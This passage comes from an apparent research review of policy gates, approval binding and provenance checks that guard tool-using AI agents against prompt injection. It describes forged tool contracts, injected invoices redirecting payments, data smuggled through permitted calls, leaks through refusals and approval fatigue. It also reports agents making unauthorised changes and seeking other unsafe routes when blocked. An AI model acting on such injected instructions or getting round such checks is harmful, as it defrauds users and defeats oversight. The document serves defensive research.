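Each prompt worked only on requests phrased in its own vocabulary. With only six wordings of each kind, the exact rates mean little, but the reversal between the two prompts appeared in both runs. Across two models and two versions of the settings tool, the check let through no protected change in 167 cases, although the models attempted one in 65 of them. That result follows from the check's code, which the test exercised in those 65 cases.

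The check covers only one tool, so an agent with a command line can edit the settings file directly, and Dispach lets an agent switch on a command line for itself. Hossain and Mahmud therefore advise against giving the agent a command line in deployments that rely on the check. A company could also keep the file where none of the agent's tools can write to it.

### ContractGuard and the facts a gate reads

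An attacker can corrupt the facts a gate uses without changing its code. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, studied this with a gate they had built, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG). For every tool, RACG reads a contract that lists what must be true before the tool runs, what effects it has, how risky it is and which authorisations it needs. RACG finds the lowest-cost sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal and offers the agent only the next tool in the sequence. If that tool is high-risk and unauthorised, RACG withholds it.

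Whoever supplies the tools may also supply their contracts. Suppose the clerk needs a summary of an email, and an attacker has relabelled a payment tool as low-risk. The false label alone achieves nothing, because making a payment is not a step towards a summary. But if the contract also falsely lists a summary as the tool's output and no prerequisites, RACG picks the tool as the shortest route. In tests with forged contracts of this kind, all six hosted models called the dangerous tool every time.

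ContractGuard checks the contracts before RACG reads them. It rejects contracts without a trusted signature, compares the rest with a trusted reference copy, and discards any effect that a running tool's contract does not declare. The first version compared only the authorisations that a tool claimed to grant. This was not enough, but scripted attacks that each targeted one part of the defence had not revealed the problem.

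Iyer and Suresh Babu then replaced the scripts with a search. For each of eight high-risk tools, the attacker had two options for who signed the contract and could choose whether to forge each of its four main fields. The attacker also had four options for forging an authorisation through another tool, and two points in the task at which to inject an instruction. That makes 2<sup>5</sup> × 4 × 2 = 256 configurations per tool and 2,048 in all.

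The search found that an attacker could get through by keeping the trusted signature and deleting the list of authorisations that a dangerous tool needed. This worked because the first version checked what a tool granted but not what it required. Iyer and Suresh Babu extended the comparison to all four fields, and no configuration then defeated the complete defence. The search tried all 256 configurations on seven of the tools. It stopped early on the eighth, a transfer tool. The agent could legitimately use that tool in its task, so a call to it did not count as a breach. With the check on running tools switched off, the search needed 44 configurations in total to find an attack on each of the seven.

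The result holds for a simulation in which tools only set and read symbols. It also assumes that nobody can tamper with the reference copy. If an attacker does, ContractGuard will restore the attacker's values. The check on effects runs after the tool does, so it can stop a false authorisation from giving access to further tools but can't reverse a payment already sent.

### A model's judgement inside the gate

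A gate can break premise 3 even when ordinary code makes the final comparison, if a model supplies one of the things being compared. Progent with automatic approval is a documented case, because GPT-4o could widen the policy after reading the attacker's text.

Mellafe Zuvic calls a design circular when the text that corrupts a call can also corrupt the rule used to check it. An invoice can change the account number in a proposed payment, but it can't change the supplier list the payment gate checks unless a model also maintains that list. If a second agent adds suppliers after reading their application emails, an outsider can get an account onto the list by persuading that agent, even though the gate's code is still deterministic.

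Mellafe Zuvic's repair allows no part of the policy to come from a model's output, even in a draft written offline, and keeps the policy fixed for the whole conversation. This works for the accounts department because people already keep its supplier list. For agents whose tasks vary, somebody would have to write rules by hand for every task. Lee and Lee's arrangement, where a model drafts the policy and a person approves it, is more practical for such agents, but the gate then depends on how carefully that person reads the draft.

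### When the executed call differs from the checked call

Premise 4 fails when two programs read the same text differently. A function in Amazon's software kit for agents installs software packages in a sandbox. It compared each package name with an incomplete list of dangerous patterns, then inserted the name into a command line. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) reports that specially written names could pass the filter. AWS fixed this in June 2026 and fixed a second parsing flaw in the same function in July. For anyone who can't upgrade, AWS recommends accepting only names that fit the strict naming rules for packages, which follows the old principle of refusing by default.

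A check can also cover too few fields, as when Yin's gate did not check an email's recipients. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) describes a web-request tool that was supposed to send a credential only to approved hostnames. But the model could also fill in a proxy field, which names a machine to relay the request, and the check did not cover that field.

Approvals fail in similar ways. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 repaired flaws from three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the product ran, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. For example, a user approved a command as displayed, and the product ran it with arguments that the display had left out. In the other five, something changed after the approval, but the product still treated the approval as valid. For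 example, a user approved a script, something rewrote it, and the product ran the new version.

A gate can prevent the mismatch between approval and execution by binding its verdict to one exact call. It first converts the call to a canonical form, a single fixed way of writing it, so that spacing and the order of fields make no difference. It then computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes. Write κ(*c*) for the canonical form of call *c* and *h* for the digest function. The gate's approval contains *h*(κ(*c*)), an expiry time and a serial number. The executor runs a call *c*′ only if

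*h*(κ(*c*′)) = *h*(κ(*c*)),

the approval has not expired and nobody has used its serial number before. If the account number changes after the check, the digests differ and the payment fails. Vercel's repaired relay follows the same principle.

A digest can't detect a change in circumstances that leaves the call the same, such as the company dropping a supplier between the approval and the payment. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authority in the same indivisible step that makes the action's effect permanent. The service that carries out the action must confirm that a live approval exists for that exact action, that the facts the approval depended on are still true, that any required earlier steps are complete, and that nobody has cancelled the task.

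All of this evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a payment against version 7 of a purchase order. The order then changes to version 8, and the manager gives a second approval but withdraws it. A gate that looks for each item separately will find that the first approval is still live and that the second contains proof that version 8 is current. Both items are authentic, so the gate can allow the payment even though no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by labelling every piece of evidence with the approval it supports.

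A single indivisible check is harder when separate services hold the approval and the payment. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation that works once, for one exact action, and expires soon. Withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a reservation already issued, so the expiry time limits how long the company is exposed. In one set of tests, using reservations added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

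Ordinary benchmarks miss these failures. Santos-Grueiro ran three tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and withdrew the customer's permission just before the agent's first change. Without protection, the five models made an unauthorised change in 13 of 15 runs, and the official scorer counted all 13 as successes because it examines only the final database. In a separate test on LangChain, the check refused 28 writes that the unmodified framework carried out without authority. The model had no turn between the loss of authority and the write, so it could not have stopped them, however cautious it was.

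### What searches, tests and proofs establish

Exhaustive search, as in ContractGuard, shows that no combination of the listed attacker choices succeeds against the researchers' model of the system. An attack can still succeed if it uses a choice outside the list or exploits a difference between the model and the real software.

Conformance tests run the real build on calls whose correct verdict is known. The 48 calls that Mellafe Zuvic wrote for ScopeGate include misspelt tool names, invisible characters and values of the wrong type, and the repaired version refuses all of them. In a further test, an attacking model read ScopeGate's reasons for each refusal and tried again for 40 rounds. None of its 29 forbidden calls passed. This is one of the few tests in which an attacker targets the gate itself, but it is small, and the gate's author ran it. Conformance tests establish only that the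 build gives the correct verdict on the calls tried.

Formal verification can cover every input. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a gate whose core is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about the code. The gate runs this same core on every call to track which sources each value came from and how often the agent has used each permission. The proofs assume that the gate handles one call at a time. They don't cover the compiler, the developer's description of what each tool does, or the Python code that passes calls to the core, so users have to trust these parts.

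Their proofs address an easy mistake to make when a company changes its policy. Suppose the accounts assistant may make one payment to the paper merchant and one to a courier, and the gate uses the first permission on the list that fits. Someone widens the merchant's permission to cover either firm. If the assistant pays the courier first, that payment uses up the widened permission. The remaining permission covers only the courier, so the gate would block an honest payment to the merchant and allow a forbidden second payment to the courier.

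Agenra checks whether a revised policy still permits every sequence of calls that the old one did. The researchers wrote 51 revisions to test it, and it certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on emails from one to two preserves every old sequence but also permits a second email. The verified core also can't enforce a rule that is missing from the policy.

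A proof about Agenra's core assumes that every call reaches the core, so it would not have exposed the flaw in Amazon's harness. The flaw would have shown up in a conformance test that sent the harness a tool call no model had made.

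## What a correctly built gate still cannot stop

Suppose the accounts department has fixed every flaw of this kind, so that premises 1 to 4 of the guarantee hold and no invoice can make the gate allow a call that its policy forbids. Premise 5, that the policy forbids every action the company would object to, is much harder to satisfy. An in-policy attack reaches its goal using only calls that the policy allows, so building the gate more carefully cannot stop it.

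### Attacks made of permitted calls

The strictest gate that Aljumaily and colleagues tested allowed only the calls that the user's task needed. It let through 2 of 156 attacks with the smaller model and 12 of 156 with the larger, all on the same task, in which the agent had to write a status report on pressure readings. These attacks made the agent report falsely that the pressure was normal. The gate permitted the tool and the file because the user had asked for a report, and it had no way to check whether the report's content was true.

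The gate fixes which attacks can pass, while the model affects how often they do. Let *w*<sub>*i*</sub> be the share of attempts in a test that aim at goal *i*, and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> the chance that the model proposes the call that achieves it. If *P* is the set of goals that an attacker can reach with permitted calls, then

attack success rate = Σ<sub>*i*∈*P*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*p*<sub>*i*</sub>.

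Changing the policy adds or removes terms from this sum, while changing the model only alters the *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. The test had 13 tasks, each with 12 attempts if the attempts were divided equally. The smaller model wrote the false report in 2 of those 12 attempts and the larger model in all 12. Since the report task was one thirteenth of the test, no model could have raised the success rate above 7.7% by complying with these attacks.

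That ceiling applies only to the attacks in the test. In a simulation by the same researchers, a fully compromised model tried every attack in their library and succeeded in 23.1% of episodes. One kind of success was a permitted email with a phishing link in its body. The researchers rate the average harm at only 0.69 out of 10, but they score the tool, not what the agent writes with it. An engineer who relied on the pressure report might rate the harm much higher.

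The accounts assistant has a similar gap, because `pay` takes a reference and the gate doesn't restrict what the reference contains. If the assistant can also read confidential notes, an injection could make it copy a line from them into the reference of a one-cent payment to a listed supplier. Yu and colleagues describe nearly the same weakness in their own gate, NOMOS. One AgentDojo attack put the user's scheduled payments into the subject line of a transfer of zero dollars. NOMOS blocked it because the payee was unknown, so disguising the data would not have helped the attacker. But a transfer with the same subject line to a payee already in the account's history would pass.

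The company can close most of this gap by requiring the reference to be an invoice number in a fixed format. It can't restrict the body of an email this way, because the body has to contain ordinary sentences.

### One account number, two meanings

Suppose the paper merchant moves to a new bank, and its next invoice, for 1,240 euros, lists the new account, 6660. A fraudster could send an identical invoice in which 6660 is the fraudster's own account. The model proposes the same call *c* in both cases, and the company's records *s* are the same, so any rule *g* gives the same result *g*(*c*, *s*). The gate must either allow both payments, including the fraudulent one, or block both and leave the merchant unpaid. Recording where the account number came from doesn't help, since it came from an invoice both times.

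The gate needs another fact, which a clerk could supply by phoning the merchant on the number already on file and recording the answer. The gate could then require that record before allowing payment to a new account. This would enforce the procedure, but the record's accuracy would still depend on the phone call.

Yin's gate ran into this problem in an AgentDojo banking task, where it refused a legitimate payee. The user tells the agent to pay the rent to a new landlord's account. By design, the landlord's account number is the same one that belongs to the attacker in other tasks. If the allowlist includes that number, the gate lets through every attack that sends money there. Yin's allowlist left it out, so the gate blocked the rent. The task accounts for 36 of the 576 cases, so blocking it could explain up to 6.3 points of the 6.9-point fall in task success.

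The landlord's case is easier than the merchant's because the user supplied the account number. A gate that tracks where values come from could accept the number from the user and refuse it from a file. If a clerk says only "pay this bill", the number has to come from the file, so the gate can't rely on that distinction.

No general rule works for tasks that have to act on untrusted content. A rule against following documents forbids the task, while a rule that lets the agent follow any document the user names also lets it follow one written by an attacker. The agent would treat a fraudulent invoice the same way as an honest one with the same text. The company therefore has to decide what it will let anyone who writes an invoice cause the agent to do. That might be one payment against an open purchase order. The limit would be different for a coding agent following a setup guide, so somebody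 has to set it for each kind of task.

### Trusted sources with the wrong value

A gate that relies on provenance can also fail when a trusted source contains untrusted text. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested 40 attacks in which a trusted document contained a block of text from outside. The test labelled whole documents, so the outside text counted as trusted too. A gate that checked only provenance allowed all 40 attacks. The same could happen to the accounts department if a colleague pasted a fraudster's letter into the company's supplier handbook.

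Provenance checks can fail even without an attacker. In another 50 test cases, the wrong value came from genuine internal material, and the provenance check accepted all 50. For example, a user asks the agent to send a summary to their manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is trustworthy and the address is real, but the user didn't ask for the summary to go there.

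Ameur and colleagues' own gate, IntentFlow, also checks each value that determines whom or what a call reaches against a list of what the user authorised. In its strict setting, it blocked all 90 of these attacks and ran all 70 accompanying legitimate tasks. But the researchers gave it a correct list of the user's intentions. A company would need a model to derive that list from each request, and any mistake in the list would carry over into the policy. The researchers also told the gate which arguments needed the strict check. When their software had to identify those arguments for unfamiliar tools, it missed 25.9% of them.

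On the main benchmark of 200 attacks, IntentFlow stopped all 134 that changed a target such as a recipient or file path. The 24 attacks that succeeded all changed content, such as the subject of an email or the text of a file. These are in-policy attacks, like the false pressure report.

A correct list of intentions can still be ambiguous. IntentFlow accepts any target that appears in the user's request, even when a malicious document contains the same value. In the landlord task, it would therefore accept the payee if an injection asked for a second transfer to the landlord's account.

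### What a refusal or a pattern of calls gives away

Preventing an agent from sending confidential data doesn't always prevent it from revealing something about that data. Suppose the agent's program fetches a supplier's public web page once for each unpaid invoice. The site's operator can count the visits and learn how many invoices are unpaid, although no request contains that number.

CaMeL, which tracks the origin of values through a plan written in advance, can leak information through the number of visits its program makes, because its labels follow values and that number is not a value in any of the calls. Its strict mode addresses this by also labelling whatever the program does inside a loop or branch with the data that controlled it. The extra labels can only add refusals, so some harmless calls fail as well. An outsider might still learn something from how long the program takes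 to run.

Refusals can leak information too. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes an agent that follows an injection and tries to read a protected file. If the gate returns "permission denied" rather than "not found", the agent learns that the file exists and can mention this in an email that the policy allows. A single refusal reveals little, but a long series could show an attacker which resources the company protects. Systems that label data miss this leak because a refused call returns no data to label.

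Chinaei's gate records each refusal as an event and treats the agent's next call as possibly influenced by it. It blocked all three attacks in a small test. Since nobody can see whether a refusal influenced the model, the gate can also block an honest call that comes next. A simpler precaution is to give the same reply for forbidden files and missing ones. An honest agent then can't tell the two apart either, so it may not find a permitted way to finish the job.

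### What refusals cost, and when they help

A policy strict enough to stop most in-policy attacks will also stop some ordinary work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a small test on AgentDojo's banking suite with an allowlist of known payees. Task success without attacks fell from 100% to 80% for both models because the gate blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. One of the models had resisted every attack without the gate, so in that test the gate blocked useful work without improving its security. The attacks were standard, and the gate might have been worth using against a better attacker.

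Blocking a bad action doesn't make the agent choose a good one. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) tested a checker on two small open models handling airline and retail customers. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), the checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has replicated the result, and the reviewers give the evidence their lowest certainty grade.

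Gates can also raise task success. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied an airline benchmark whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures they observed with GPT-4o-mini, the agent left the database in a wrong state and no tool reported an error. They added four deterministic checks, and task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second set of runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

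The checks helped because a forbidden cancellation both broke the policy and made the task fail. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. The agents succeeded in all 16 attempts with the checks, compared with at most one in 16 without them. The check was based on the booking record, not the customer's story. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the researchers didn't repeat that test. Part of the gain may come from the explanation given with each refusal, which the agents could use to choose another action.

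Almost all of the benefit came from the cancellation check, which made 161 refusals, all correct. The baggage check refused 42 changes, 40 of which were part of a correct solution. In another task, the agent met repeated refusals and never succeeded. Similar checks brought no gain where the tools already enforced the rules, as in a retail benchmark. The whole set was designed for reliability rather than security, since it lets a call run if a check crashes.

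The baggage check shows that even people who know the rules can struggle to write a policy correctly. Language models may do worse. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models translated ordinary descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Payment rules are simpler than many planning problems, but the danger is similar, because a gate will reliably enforce a rule even if it is wrong.

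*Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for accepting some unnecessary refusals, because an agent can recover from a refusal but not from an unnoticed error. This is sensible for a payment to a stranger, which may be impossible to get back. It is less convincing when the refusal does lasting harm, for example if a late payment causes a supplier to cancel an urgent delivery.

### Smaller permissions and human approval

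The most dependable way to limit in-policy attacks is to permit less. The company's policy caps each payment at 5,000 euros but not the number of payments, so an injection could make the assistant pay a listed supplier repeatedly. If the policy also allowed at most *n* payments a month, the monthly loss couldn't exceed 5,000*n* euros, whatever the model did. Matching each payment to a purchase order would reduce the loss further. The company could still pay an inflated bill within the limit, and would have more rules to maintain.

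A person can decide cases that the rules can't. In one of Ameur and colleagues' tests, IntentFlow had trouble identifying the right destination and allowed only 14 of 30 honest requests. Referring unclear cases to the user raised that number to 28. Ameur and colleagues assumed that the user always answered correctly, which is optimistic.

Approving an exact call ensures that the bank receives what the clerk saw, but the clerk may still have approved it because of a false belief. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for banking agents, has a category of scams in which a criminal manipulates a verified customer into authorising a payment. The customer's identity and the payment details are correct, but the money still goes to the criminal.

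An attacker can also keep sending requests until one is approved. If a reviewer approves 10% of bad requests and each decision is independent, the attacker has a 65% chance of at least one approval after ten requests and over 99% after fifty. Fatigue raises the share of bad requests that the reviewer approves.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who initially catches 90% of bad requests and becomes less careful as requests accumulate. With no gate in front of the reviewer, a compromised model eventually got a severe action approved in every episode. Automatically refusing everything after the first request reduced this to 17.3% of episodes. Behind their strictest gate, severe actions never got through, and reviewing even minor actions once the agent had read untrusted text cut the average harm score from 0.69 to 0.26. This required about 0.57 approvals per honest task. The simulation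 supports putting a gate in front of human review, but it can't predict how often a real reviewer would be fooled because the reviewer's error rates are assumptions.

Delaying an action gives people time to notice a mistake. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) points out that scanning a file can prevent a later transfer, but scanning the bank's confirmation can't undo one that has already happened. The company could hold the first payment to any new account for two days while a clerk phones the supplier. The hold only helps if someone makes the call. Delays also don't suit tasks whose next step needs the result, and a delay can't recall a confidential email already sent.

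### When a fact is only probable

Some policies depend on facts that nobody can look up. For example, a company may forbid sending confidential text to outsiders but not have labelled its files, so a classifier has to estimate the probability that each file is confidential. The usual approach is to choose a threshold, such as 50%, and treat every file below it as safe.

Thresholds discard information. Suppose an email draws on two messages, one with a 45% chance of being confidential and the other with a 25% chance. If both fall below the gate's threshold, the gate lets the email out. But the chance that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

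Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, keep the probabilities and calculate how likely the whole sequence of actions is to break the policy. In their example, an agent redacts a file that has a 90% chance of being sensitive, using a tool that fails 10% of the time. It then combines the result with a second file that has a 20% chance of being sensitive, and sends everything to an outsider. If all these events were independent, the chance of a leak would be

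0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 27.2%.

They may not be independent. The redaction tool might fail on exactly the kind of sensitive data that the first file contains. In that case the redacted file could be sensitive up to 10% of the time, and if this never coincided with the second file being sensitive, the total would be

min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 30%.

A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would allow the email under the first calculation and block it under the second. Calculating the exact worst case takes too long for complicated sequences, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute an estimate that can be too high but never too low.

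The bound is valid only if the failure rates are, and the researchers assume that attackers can't influence them. That assumption is reasonable for a tool that only processes the company's own files, but doubtful for a classifier that reads a stranger's text. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks bypassed most of the detectors more than 90% of the time. If an attacker could always make the redaction fail, the worst case in the example would rise from 30% to 100%. The method therefore accounts well for errors that attackers don't cause, but it doesn't make a detector a hard control.

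### Soft controls alongside a gate

Soft controls can reduce how often a model attempts the attacks that a gate has to allow. Aljumaily and colleagues added two soft controls in front of their strictest gate: a detector, and markers around untrusted text. The smaller model's proposal rate fell from 64% to 12% and the larger model's from 84% to 0%. No attack, including the false pressure report, succeeded against either model.

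This did not measurably reduce the larger model's task success. The smaller model completed 44% of honest tasks, down from 71% with the gate alone. The attacks also stayed fixed, and nobody tried to get past the detector. In the simulation, where a compromised model ignored the soft controls, adding them to the gate left the attack success rate at 23.1%.

Soft controls are also one of the few defences that cover text outside tool calls, such as a false statement in the assistant's closing message to the clerk.

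Suppose the company limits the assistant to one payment of at most 5,000 euros per invoice, and soft controls let 1% of in-policy attacks succeed. The average loss per malicious invoice is then at most 50 euros. If an attacker finds a wording that always works, the average can rise to 5,000 euros, the most the gate allows.
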